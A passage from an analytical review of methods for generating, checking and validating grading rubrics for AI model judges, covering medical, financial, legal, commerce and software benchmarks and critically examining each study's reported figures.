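With similar examples in the prompt, only one of 12 criteria had its sign reversed, and a perfect answer would score 47/57, or 0.82. Random examples show the model the same sign convention and also brought the average close to the physicians', at 0.397. Software that checked for reversed signs would cost very little and might produce part of the improvement without any physicians' rubrics.

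The benefit of choosing similar examples over random ones is less clear. When the model reasoned before writing, the correlation rose only from 0.466 with random examples to 0.495 with similar ones. Switching the reasoning off raised it to 0.545, but the paper gives no result for random examples without reasoning.

Retrieval also made rubrics more repetitive. The rubric for the woman in labour gives 10 points for advising a transfer if complications arise and deducts 10 for failing to stress it, the same kind of double counting that lowered the answer's score in the haemophilia case. Each question in this test had only one answer, so the correlation compares answers to different questions. It doesn't show whether a rubric correctly ranks different answers to the same question, which a developer needs to know when choosing between two models.

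### Learning from experts' preferences

Choosing the better of two research reports takes less work than writing a rubric for them. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used such choices to train a model that writes rubrics. They drew on 16 experts with master's degrees or higher. At least three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority decided which report was better. The researchers kept only pairs in which both reports were fairly good, since an obvious difference would teach the model little.

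During training, the model writes several rubrics for a question, each with weighted criteria. A judge scores both reports from 1 to 10 on every criterion and calculates a weighted average for each report. A rubric earns +1 if the report the experts preferred scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Another model awards points for the rubric's quality, and the rubric loses a point if a program can't read its format. The model learns to write rubrics that predict the experts' choices.

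| Method | Experts' choice predicted |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports without a rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-30B writes a rubric, before training | 58.5% |
| The same model, trained only on model opinion | 61.5% |
| The same model, trained only on experts' choices | 64.8% |
| The same model, trained on both | 65.7% |

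Writing a rubric barely helped GPT-5, much as on RubricBench. A smaller model trained on the experts' choices scored about five points higher than GPT-5. The test set has only about 565 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about four points in either direction, but the result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that prompted models lack information about what people prefer. People wrote the general rubric, yet it did no better than chance, so human authorship guarantees very little.

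Lv and colleagues compare their 65.7% with the 71.4% of cases in which two experts agreed, which they treat as a practical upper bound. The true limit could be much higher, because the test labels are majority votes. If each expert independently picked the better report 83% of the time, two experts would agree 71.4% of the time, but a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. A rubric that always identified the better report would then match 92% of the labels. If instead the experts all agreed on some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, the limit would be 71.4%. Lv and colleagues believe most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs, but the agreement figures are consistent with both cases and so don't establish how much of it does.

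### Choosing from a bank that experts curated

A more cautious design has experts set the criteria and lets a model choose only which ones apply. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built RubricsTree this way for assistants that answer personal health questions using data such as sleep and heart-rate records. A panel of eight health researchers and engineers, led by a physician, reviewed about 4,000 real questions and arranged more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree, with broad skills at the top and single checks at the bottom. For each question, a model starts at the top and follows only the relevant branches.

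Every branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it. If a tree splits into two branches, one with two criteria and the other with ten, each criterion on the smaller branch counts for 1/4 of the total and each on the larger one for 1/20. This avoids arguments over weights, but a criterion's influence depends on how many others share its branch, regardless of its medical importance.

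Six experts, including one physician, agreed more closely with RubricsTree than with an existing judge that rates answers on broad principles. The intraclass correlation was 0.876 with RubricsTree and 0.291 with the existing judge, and Cohen's kappa was 0.787 and 0.431, respectively. In another test, the team gave the assistant false health data to see whether its answers would score lower. Scores fell in at least 97% of cases under RubricsTree, compared with 49% to 58% under the existing judge. When the team removed important instructions instead, scores under RubricsTree fell in only 63% to 76% of cases.

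These are large improvements, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can write criteria, because people had already decided on the list. The experts seem to have judged individual criteria, so their agreement mainly shows that yes-or-no checks are easier to apply consistently than broad principles. The grading panel was also only "mostly disjoint" from the panel that built the tree, so the same physician may have sat on both. The automated step, selecting criteria, matched experts' selections 80.6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a selection error could leave out a rare safety check.

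### Researching the answer before writing the rubric

In finance, a useful criterion often has to contain a particular number, which a fixed bank of criteria can't supply. An answer that gives the wrong ratio still meets the criterion "States the company's debt ratio." *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up such numbers before it writes the criteria.

Experts first write general principles for good investment research. Models use these principles to draft criteria for common tasks, such as projecting revenue, and experts screen the resulting bank of 200 tasks. For a new question, one model separates the task from details such as the company and the dates, then looks for a matching task in the bank. GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values, using only sources from before a fixed date, and records where each value came from. Claude Opus 5, made by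 a different company, reopens the sources and redoes the calculations. A program enforces rules on the points, and a run that keeps failing goes to a person.

One question about a company, QVC, required two debt ratios. The draft rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to the twelve-month figure used to calculate them. The review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the twelve-month figure to 15. It also removed a requirement for primary company filings, which was not in the question.

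Lee and colleagues compared the system with five simpler generators, all of which used GPT-5.6 Sol, on three sets of questions with expert rubrics. Eight models answered every question, and three judges scored the same answers under each rubric. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two rubrics rank the answers to a question, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the same order.

| Question set | Kendall's tau | Average gap in score, points | Expert criteria matched, including the value |
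|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 0.616 (0.522) | 19.0 (26.1) | 60.8% (32.5%) |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 0.678 (0.620) | 19.2 (19.9) | 80.8% (46.4%) |
| FrontierFinance | 0.510 (0.536) | 22.2 (20.7) | 40.7% (32.9%) |

The figures in brackets are the best result by any simpler generator. The system is clearly better at stating the experts' values. It is convincingly better at scoring like them only on BigFinanceBench, and elsewhere the differences from the best rival could be chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.616 means the two rubrics order about 81% of answer pairs the same way, which may be good enough to compare models over many questions. But a typical gap of 19 points is far too wide for anyone who needs the score itself, since an answer the experts would score 70 might get 51 or 89.

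When Lee and colleagues ignored the expected values and checked only whether a generated criterion covered the same point as an expert's, two simpler generators beat their system on all three sets. Yet one of them, Qworld, also had the lowest tau on all three. This is another reason to be wary of resemblance, since a generator can match many of an expert's points by listing everything an answer might mention, even if its criteria don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

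### Expert rubrics as a target

The system did worst on FrontierFinance, and Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the expert rubrics, which list many facts not requested in the questions. Most of these rubrics have around 21 criteria, but one has 339, and the researchers left out its question.

Suppose a question asks for five figures and the expert rubric gives one point for each of 20 facts, including those five. A concise answer with all five scores 25%. A long answer that omits two of them but mentions 12 of the other facts scores 75%. A generated rubric that covers only the five requested figures would rank the two answers in the opposite order, and this would count against the generator in the comparison.

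Some unrequested facts, like the rest breaks on the walking tour, may be implicit criteria rather than padding. It's impossible to tell which from the question's text alone, so someone who would use the answer has to judge.

Lee and colleagues had three in-house analysts compare the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they would rather grade with. The analysts chose the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with seven ties. They rarely preferred the expert rubrics on FrontierFinance, so low agreement with those rubrics may not mean that the generated ones were worse.

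This evidence is useful but limited. The analysts belong to the organisation that built the system and may share its idea of a good rubric. They had no reference answers, and two of the three used an AI assistant to check figures. They also complained that the generated rubrics had missing steps, tolerances that were too wide and, in some cases, the same fault of scoring things nobody had asked for.

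Lee and colleagues also tested the system on ten finance tasks from *ProfBench*, for which experts had graded three answers each. The system agreed with the experts' ordering more often than any other generator did, but ten tasks give at most 30 pairs of answers, far too few to confirm a small lead.

Medical rubrics have similar flaws. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labour gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help a prolonged labour to progress, and deducts 10 for advising "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. A physician may see a difference between these criteria, but a model judge could easily apply both to the same sentence. A generated rubric that left out the first criterion would be less similar to the physicians' rubric but possibly better.

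Preferences avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's list, but they are also swayed by other things, such as length or a confident tone. Anyone choosing a generator therefore has to decide which target suits their purpose. An examiner who must apply a published standard needs agreement with expert scores, while the developer of a general chatbot may care more about preferences.

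### The work that people still do

| Method | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Support Vector Rubrics (Sun and colleagues) | Preferences on about 36,600 pairs of answers |
| Retrieval of similar rubrics (*RubricRAG*) | Physicians' rubrics for thousands of health questions |
| Trained rubric writer (Lv and colleagues) | At least three expert votes on each of 5,651 pairs of reports |
| RubricsTree (Zhang and colleagues) | More than 100 curated criteria and a review of about 4,000 questions |
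| FinAutoRubric (Lee and colleagues) | Principles, screening of 200 tasks, and help when a run fails |

Sun and colleagues say that their method needs no human annotation of rubrics, which is accurate, but people still had to label the pairs. Lv and colleagues collected almost 17,000 votes, each of which required an expert to read two long reports. Writing a rubric for every question might not have taken much longer. The trained model saves experts' time afterwards, because it can write rubrics for new questions without their help.

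The extent of that saving depends on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. Preferences among chatbot answers contain few refusals, which Sun and colleagues think partly explains why their method is weak on safety. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect other languages, populations or types of care to require new rounds of curation. An institution using FinAutoRubric can apply its principles to new questions and later dates without writing each rubric, but the models may need more than an hour and a half of research and review for each question.

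It is also unclear how much of FinAutoRubric's success comes from its experts. Its tau on BigFinanceBench fell from 0.616 to 0.581 without the bank of tasks and to 0.523 without the models' reviews, but both versions kept the experts' principles. The simplest rival, which had neither principles nor research, scored 0.488. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version that did the research and review without any expert guidance, which would show what the guidance adds.

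A modest amount of expert material may be enough to improve a rubric's content. On ResearchRubrics, which has only 101 questions, retrieving the rubrics of the most similar questions as examples raised similarity in meaning to the experts' rubrics from 0.514 to 0.576, while random examples gave 0.501. *RubricRAG* reports no correlation of scores for that set, so it is still unknown whether the improved rubrics also grade more like the experts' rubrics.

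## Studies of how people and models write criteria

Every generator in the previous section had a target that people had already set, such as an expert's rubric or a choice between two answers. But people often have to grade outputs before they can work out their criteria, even though they need criteria to grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied practitioners using EvalGen, a tool in which a user and a model develop evaluation criteria together while the user grades sample outputs. The practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

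### What people learn by grading

Suppose a nurse writes the criterion "says when to see a doctor" for the parent's question about fever. The first few answers meet it. The next one also meets it, but it lists 14 warning signs, with a stiff neck twelfth. A worried parent might stop reading before reaching that urgent sign, so the nurse adds a criterion about putting urgent signs first. Drift can also change how she interprets an existing criterion. After reading several answers that say only "see a doctor if you're concerned", she may decide that this is too vague to count.

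A developer who gives all the grading to a model judge keeps control of the criteria, so this seems safer than handing over the criteria themselves. Criteria drift makes that control less reassuring, because the developer loses the experience of grading that would have improved the criteria. The judge could apply the nurse's original criterion correctly to 10,000 answers, and nobody would notice that the stiff neck was in twelfth place.

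Shankar and colleagues' small, qualitative study shows that criteria change, but not that they improve. If 20 answers in a row don't include a question about the child's age, a grader might drop that criterion as unrealistic, which would lower the standard to suit the model. Some of the practitioners' criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs they had seen, and may not suit the next model. Reading the answers isn't always necessary, since RubricBench's annotators wrote useful criteria mostly from the requests alone.

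People can keep learning from samples without grading every answer. If one answer in 200 has a problem that nobody anticipated, a random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including such an answer, but six samples of that size together have a 78% chance. Regular small reviews would find many problems that a single check before launch would miss.

A review can reveal missing criteria only if the reviewers grade the answers themselves. Reviewers who only approve the judge's verdicts are checking them against the existing rubric, and a missing criterion has no verdict to check. Reviewers could instead say what is good and bad about each answer before they see the rubric, much as BusinessCaseBench's annotators did.

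Automation also makes drift easier to handle. A person who changes a criterion after grading 300 answers has to regrade them or leave the old grades in place. A model judge can regrade all 300 at once, which would cost about $36 at the prices of the most expensive judge in the Rwandan study.

### Criteria for a whole dataset

Models also change their criteria when they see examples, but the new criteria are not always closer to the ones people use. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four datasets that people had already graded. In one condition, the models saw only a description of the task, and in another they also saw sample inputs, each with a good and a bad output. With these examples, Llama's match with the human criteria rose from 73% to 94%, but GPT-4o's fell from 86% to 68%.

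Siro and colleagues, who call their method GER-Eval, report that the overlap with human criteria exceeds 80% on most of the datasets. Their detailed results don't support this, since the averages over the five models, shown below, exceed 80% on only two of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Overlap without examples | Overlap with examples | Results above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR (conversation) | 91% | 82% | 7 of 10 |
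| HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers) | 83% | 88% | 7 of 10 |
| SumPubMed (biomedical summaries) | 73% | 62% | 3 of 10 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 61% | 49% | 0 of 10 |

The lists are short, so a single criterion can change these figures a lot. With examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote five distinct criteria for SummEval, and only one matched a human criterion. That is an overlap of 20%, and one more match would have raised it to 40%.

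Even 60% is high compared with RubricBench, where 24% to 46% of generated criteria matched a human one, probably because the tasks differ. In GER-Eval, a model writes one list of criteria for a whole dataset and has to match a human list of general dimensions. For SummEval, these are coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, which anyone who has read about summarisation could name. The models may also have seen those four words in training, since the dataset's paper dates from 2021. RubricBench requires a separate list for each request, so knowing general criteria such as coherence isn't enough. For a walking tour for elderly people, for example, a model has to realise that the tour needs rest breaks.

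The overlap is also only the share of the model's criteria that match human ones, so it doesn't reflect human criteria that the model left out. A list containing only "coherence" would score 100% on SummEval while missing three of the four dimensions.

Siro and colleagues then had the models apply the criteria. To test consistency, they compared each model's scores with and without scored examples in the prompt. Averaged over all models and datasets, the correlation was 0.71 with the models' own criteria and 0.76 with human criteria. The higher correlation with human criteria is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that models interpret their own criteria better. That conclusion seems to rest partly on an uneven comparison between a model's agreement with itself under its own criteria and its agreement with people under human criteria.

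Agreement between different models depended heavily on the subject. When all five applied Llama's criteria to USR conversations, the intraclass correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81. With GPT-4o's criteria, it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. On the biomedical summaries, it stayed below 0.2 for every criterion from either model. For accuracy, it was 0.16 with GPT-4o's criterion and 0.07 with Llama's, so a summary's accuracy score depended more on which model judged it than on the summary itself.

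Who wrote the criteria may have little to do with this. The models also did badly on the biomedical summaries when they used human-written criteria. Their correlation with human scores was between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 on USR. Checking a biomedical summary takes knowledge that criteria can't supply, however they are worded. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may have more of that knowledge.

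### Requirements that the question leaves out

General dimensions are least useful for implicit criteria. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put implicit criteria in a separate category and found that leading research agents lost points largely because they missed implicit context.

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such a criterion. The benchmark has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. In one, a user had lost access to an account on Taobao, a shopping site, and mentioned making four new accounts in half an hour. The experts' rubric gave credit for explaining that security systems commonly treat this as a warning sign. Most of the models' answers didn't explain this, although the user needed to know it to get the account back.

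Another question was about removing spyware. Suddenly removing it can provoke a domestic abuser to violence, but most models gave technical instructions with no warning. This question tested the models' answers rather than their criteria. However, a model that omits the danger from its answer may also omit it from a rubric, which would then give the dangerous answer full marks.

Experts can also leave out criteria that fall outside their own field. HelpBench's rubrics don't cover any part of a question that asks for relationship advice or general technical support, because the experts limited themselves to privacy, safety and security. This keeps it clear what the benchmark measures, but a high score doesn't show that the answer dealt with everything the user asked.

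### Eight faults in rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in the rubrics themselves, whereas GER-Eval compares rubrics with an expert's list and so cannot detect faults in that list. Three experts annotated 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three by models. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of faults from the experts' written critiques, and the experts revised it over four rounds, until new rubrics revealed no new faults.

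The table gives an example of each fault and how often the annotators found it in a sample of about 20 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics.

| Fault | Example of a faulty rubric | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary gets 10 points for being clear and sufficiently detailed | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point item requires a summary to be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | 26% | 60% |
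| Ungrounded | The totals on 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the correct totals | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku about winter must have five academic citations | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, but only tone, grammar and spelling earn points | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | 0% | 13% |
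| Low signal | The task is to return only a database query, but the points are for helpfulness and tone | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant | An essay earns separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand | 26% | 23% |

Models tended to write criteria that were vague or combined several requirements, while people more often wrote criteria that were too strict or irrelevant. Qi and colleagues conclude that models should draft a broad set of criteria and experts should then refine it. The advice is sensible, but the comparison behind it is rough. The annotators labelled whole rubrics, so a long rubric had more chances to contain an unreasonable demand. The human-written rubrics in ResearchRubrics averaged 1,059 words, while the averages for the model-written collections ranged from 68 to 145. The collections also cover different tasks.

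Some of the human criteria labelled "rigid" may be implicit criteria that the annotators didn't recognise. Qi and colleagues don't count a criterion as rigid if it follows reasonably from the prompt, but seeing what follows can take expertise. To someone who knows nothing about domestic abuse, a criterion that requires a warning about removing spyware might look like a demand the user never made. Annotators agreed less about rigidity than about any other fault, with raw agreement of 80%, which Qi and colleagues attribute to different thresholds for calling a criterion too strict.

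Across the eight faults, raw agreement averaged 87% and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.64, ranging from 0.54 for non-atomic criteria to 0.86 for low signal. These figures are rough estimates because they come from the final round, which covered only ten rubrics.

The number of faults in a rubric is only weakly related to how well it works. In the two collections with human preferences between answers, rubrics that led a judge to disagree with people had 3.66 faults on average, compared with 3.15 for the others, a correlation of 0.16. Counting faults weights them all equally, though a duplicate criterion about clear prose does much less damage than a missing warning about violence.

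### Whether models can find the faults

A model that could find these faults reliably would be useful for checking both human- and model-written rubrics. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 50 new rubrics and report a highest F1 of 0.925 against the annotators' labels, for detecting subjective criteria, the most common fault. Of the 48 rubrics they analysed, 35 had this fault, so a program that called every rubric subjective would score 0.84.

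Both models scored 0 on hackable rubrics, though only four rubrics had this fault, so the figure is very uncertain. The fault is hard to detect because a checker has to imagine an answer that exploits the rubric, whereas vague wording is visible in the text. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a user wants to save contacts from a JSON file to a database. The rubric asks for step-by-step guidance, reasons for each step and attention to beginners, but does not require the code to work. The automated check noticed the subjective, bundled and missing criteria but did not notice that an answer with broken code could get full marks.

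Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for the same eight faults in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations with physician-written criteria. Depending on the model, 11% to 30% of criteria were flagged as non-atomic and 2% to 42% of rubrics as hackable. Pairs of models agreed poorly on which items had a given fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30. The same models agreed much more closely on whether answers met the criteria, with a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88.

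Models that largely agree on how to apply a criterion can still disagree about whether it is a good one, so a developer can't validate a rubric by asking only one model to review it.

By majority vote, the five models judged 56% of the physicians' criteria misaligned or rigid and found that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion the prompt implied. The 89% figure is believable because the benchmark averages only about two criteria per conversation. The 56% figure could mean that many of the criteria are too strict, or that the models failed to identify the physicians' reasons for including them. Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels to settle this, and they warn against treating any single model's rates as correct.

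### People as editors

When developers can't rely on a model alone to write or check criteria, they often have it write a draft for people to correct. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 120 tasks in which software agents edit PowerPoint files. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each task, including short programs to check the edited slides. Six experts revised the drafts, exchanged them and revised them again. This took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task.

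Gandhi and colleagues say that the drafts greatly sped up the work, though they don't report how long it would have taken without them. They also say that they can't produce rubrics on the scale that training would require, because extensive editing is still needed.

The experts did more than correct wording. They tried each rubric on tasks completed to different degrees, which gave them some of the experience that EvalGen's users got from grading. The team also changed how the scores combine. A rule borrowed from an earlier benchmark gave an attempt zero if it completely failed any critical check, and this often wiped out real progress. Their replacement is

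score = average of critical checks − 0.3 × (1 − average of other checks), with any result below zero raised to zero.

Suppose an agent adds the right circle to a diagram but puts it in the wrong place, so it passes one of two critical checks and all the non-critical ones. It scores 0 under the old rule and 0.5 under the new one. If it also failed half of the non-critical checks, its score under the new rule would be 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

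Even after this editing, partly finished work was hard to score. For 30 of the tasks, annotators made attempts representing four levels of progress. The rubrics gave the right level for every attempt with no progress, 44% of those with some progress, 62% of those with significant progress and 89% of the perfect ones. Gandhi and colleagues corrected the faults this exposed before testing any agents, so the final rubrics are probably a little better.

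In HelpBench, experts did a larger share of the writing. One researcher drafted the factual criteria for each question, using official documentation, other websites, hands-on tests or a draft by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second expert then checked the rubric and often changed it extensively. The first researcher could see two sample answers while writing and later used the finished rubric to score another answer. The writing process therefore included some grading, but this ended once the rubrics were final.

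People who edit a model's draft criteria may overlook missing ones, even in a long review. Someone who starts with ten plausible criteria may fix the vague or bundled ones without considering what else belongs on the list. Writing down a few criteria before opening the draft would be an easy precaution. Comparing them with the draft would also reveal how much it had left out, which a record of the edits alone can't do.

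### Rewording criteria for the judge

People who edit rubrics also increasingly write for a model judge. In HelpBench, every rubric includes the same criteria for delivery, such as tone and relevance. Meiklejohn and colleagues had the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, explain its verdicts on random sets of questions and compared its interpretation with their own. They then reworded the descriptions of the delivery criteria and repeated the process until the correlation with human scores stopped improving. The final correlation was 0.78 for delivery, 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.85 overall.

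This kind of rewording can improve the description. The team kept its own grading as the standard and changed the description to match it, so the new wording may state what the experts had always meant. A clearer description also helps human graders, and reading the judge's explanations is a quick way to find ambiguous phrases.

The final correlation of 0.78 is somewhat too high if the team measured it on the same answers it had used for the rewording. The new wording may also work better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with other judges. GER-Eval's results on biomedical summaries show that models can interpret the same criterion very differently, so a team that changes judges needs to check the wording again.

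Criteria can also be lost before any rewording starts, which is harder to notice. Meiklejohn and colleagues made the factual criteria as objective as possible to suit the judge. That probably contributed to the correlation of 0.96, but it also gives writers a reason to leave out whatever they can't state objectively. For example, they might omit "doesn't frighten someone who is already being stalked" because it is harder to check than "tells the user to change the password."

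Splitting bundled criteria is another way to suit the judge, and Dixit and Hosseini measured how it affects scores. If a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three treatments, an answer that mentions one earns all 6. If an editor splits the criterion into three 2-point items, the same answer earns only 2. If the criterion instead requires all three treatments, splitting it raises that answer's score from 0 to 2.

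They split all such criteria in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered every model's average score by 2.4 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised every average by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Splitting both kinds lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change the order of the six models. In one test, scores on just the affected conversations fell by 15.9 points. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one" criteria deduct points, splitting them reduced the deductions and raised most models' scores.

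Dixit and Hosseini advise rubric authors to write bundled requirements as separate items. Splitting an "all of" criterion usually makes sense because it gives credit for partial success, except where a partial answer is useless or dangerous. But splitting can change the meaning of an "at least one of" criterion. If any of three drugs would be a good choice, an answer that recommends one does everything the physician wanted, yet separate items would reward listing all three. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the author may have intended the original wording, and that clinicians are needed to decide which version is better.

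A simple test can show whether rewording a criterion made it clearer or changed its meaning. One group of people grades a set of answers under the old wording, and another group with similar expertise grades the same answers under the new wording. If the two groups give similar verdicts and the model judge now agrees with them more often, the rewording has helped the judge without much change in meaning. If the human verdicts shift, the criterion now measures something else, and its author has to decide whether that is an improvement.

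## Tests against outcomes outside the rubric, and training on rubric scores

A bad answer can score highly on a rubric that is clearly worded and easy to apply. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal work, describes a Polish study in which a model judge received an examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments that the committee had given 8 to 37 points and failed for fundamental errors.

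An expert who could only add up points from the same list might also have given high marks. The expert and the model would then have agreed closely on a wrong score. To find this kind of fault, researchers need an outcome they can establish without the rubric, such as a payment or a program that runs. If scores don't track the outcome, the problem may lie in the criteria, the weights or the judge.

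Outcomes can also be a misleading test of a rubric. A strong legal brief may lose because the facts are against the client, so a rubric that predicted which side won might be measuring the strength of the case rather than the quality of the brief. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for not using court results in *JudgmentBench*. They instead built differences in quality into the answers.

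### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of work typical of large American law firms. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences between the levels were realistic for junior lawyers' work.

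Fifty-one practising attorneys, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. On each task, an attorney took one answer from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or picked the better answer in each pair.

| | Rubric scores | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
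| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first two rows describe the same judgments but give very different impressions because the correlation pools all the attorneys' judgments on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. Pooling magnifies a modest advantage. If 17 attorneys each picked the better answer 67% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. At 54% each, the majority would be right only 64% of the time. So a correlation of 0.908 doesn't mean that one attorney's comparison is nearly always correct, though the rubric scores clearly carried less information about the intended quality than the comparisons did.

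When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, if a criterion requires a memo to mention a termination clause, a memo that quotes the clause gets the same points as one that also explains how the client could use it.

Length complicates the result, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Always choosing the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one much more often than the attorneys did. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of these new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer in only 43.7% of the new pairs, compared with 70.3% of the original ones.

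If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, an excellent answer would win about 57% of the time against a weaker answer of equal length. About two-thirds of its original advantage over chance would then be due to length. But longer answers often contain more analysis, so some of the rewritten answers may really have been better. It would help to know how the lengthened answers score under the rubric, because length may have influenced those scores too.

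The comparison doesn't establish that lawyers should abandon rubrics. Yang and colleagues caution that different rubrics might have done better, and that comparing answers doesn't show why one is better. *SoK* also cites a study of American law exams in which a judge that compared answers using the rubric did about as well as one that scored each answer separately.

Like the attorneys, all eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested picked the higher level more often in comparisons than with rubric scores. For GPT-5.4, deductions cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned, and its rubric scores tracked quality considerably better without the deductions. Model judges also have trouble reproducing the attorneys' own rubric scores. *RubriX* (2026) tested several judges, and none had an average rank correlation above 0.068 with those scores when ordering the answers to a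 single task.

### Which qualities went with a sale

A payment is stronger evidence of quality than an instruction to write well. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese matchmaking service that parents pay to find partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and the company's human consultants on seven dimensions, each from 1 to 5. Company records showed that 25 had led to a payment.

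| Dimension | Rank correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two dimensions were statistically significant after a correction for testing seven at once. The total did worse than either, as one would expect if it gives weight to qualities that have little to do with payment. But each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gap between the total and those two dimensions could be due to chance.

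They also tried weights designed using an earlier pilot, which gave pacing 40% of the total and memory nothing. These weights raised the correlation to 0.351, compared with 0.291 for the original weights in the same analysis. Because the new weights came from the earlier pilot, the 60 conversations were a reasonable but small test of them.

The pilot suggests that outcome studies can mislead when researchers select human and AI conversations differently. It covered 14 conversations, some with human consultants and some with an AI one, and those that led to a sale had lower average scores than those that didn't. But the researchers had drawn the human conversations from completed sales and chosen the AI conversations for high engagement, and human consultants made all three sales in the analysis. When the researchers used only human consultants, higher scores went with more sales.

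Even the larger sample doesn't show that asking about needs causes parents to pay. A parent who already intends to pay may answer questions more fully and give the consultant less reason to push, and the judge would then rate the consultant more highly. Chen and colleagues didn't control for the parent's initial intentions. They did control for the length of the conversation, which slightly strengthened the link with pacing.

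They conclude that memory is irrelevant to payment, but the correlation would also be near zero if the judge had measured memory badly. Human ratings of memory in the same conversations would help tell these explanations apart.

Payment also measures the company's success. If pressuring elderly parents increased sales, a rubric weighted to predict payment would give higher scores for pressure. Its scores could predict sales well and still be a poor measure of whether parents received good advice.

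### Code that passes hidden tests

Software has an outcome closer to what users want, because a program can check whether a repair works. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used 500 programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each problem comes with tests, hidden from the models, that the repair must pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the existing code for each problem and wrote a weighted checklist. GPT-5 then applied the checklist to proposed repairs without running them.

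The scores predicted the test results well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.886, meaning that a randomly chosen passing repair would outscore a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from differences between problems, since repairs to easy problems probably pass more often and also score higher. Choosing among repairs to the same problem is a stricter test.

| How one of 16 repairs was chosen | Problems solved, Qwen3-32B | Problems solved, Qwen3-Coder |
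|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5 rates each repair without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5 applies the checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Using the hidden tests (the best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Using the checklist to choose among Qwen3-32B's repairs closed just over 60% of the gap between random and perfect choice. GPT-5 closed half of that gap without a checklist, so much of the success comes from having a capable model read the code. The checklist still added 3.5 to 4 points. On RubricBench's hard pairs, by contrast, the criteria that models wrote for themselves often added almost nothing.

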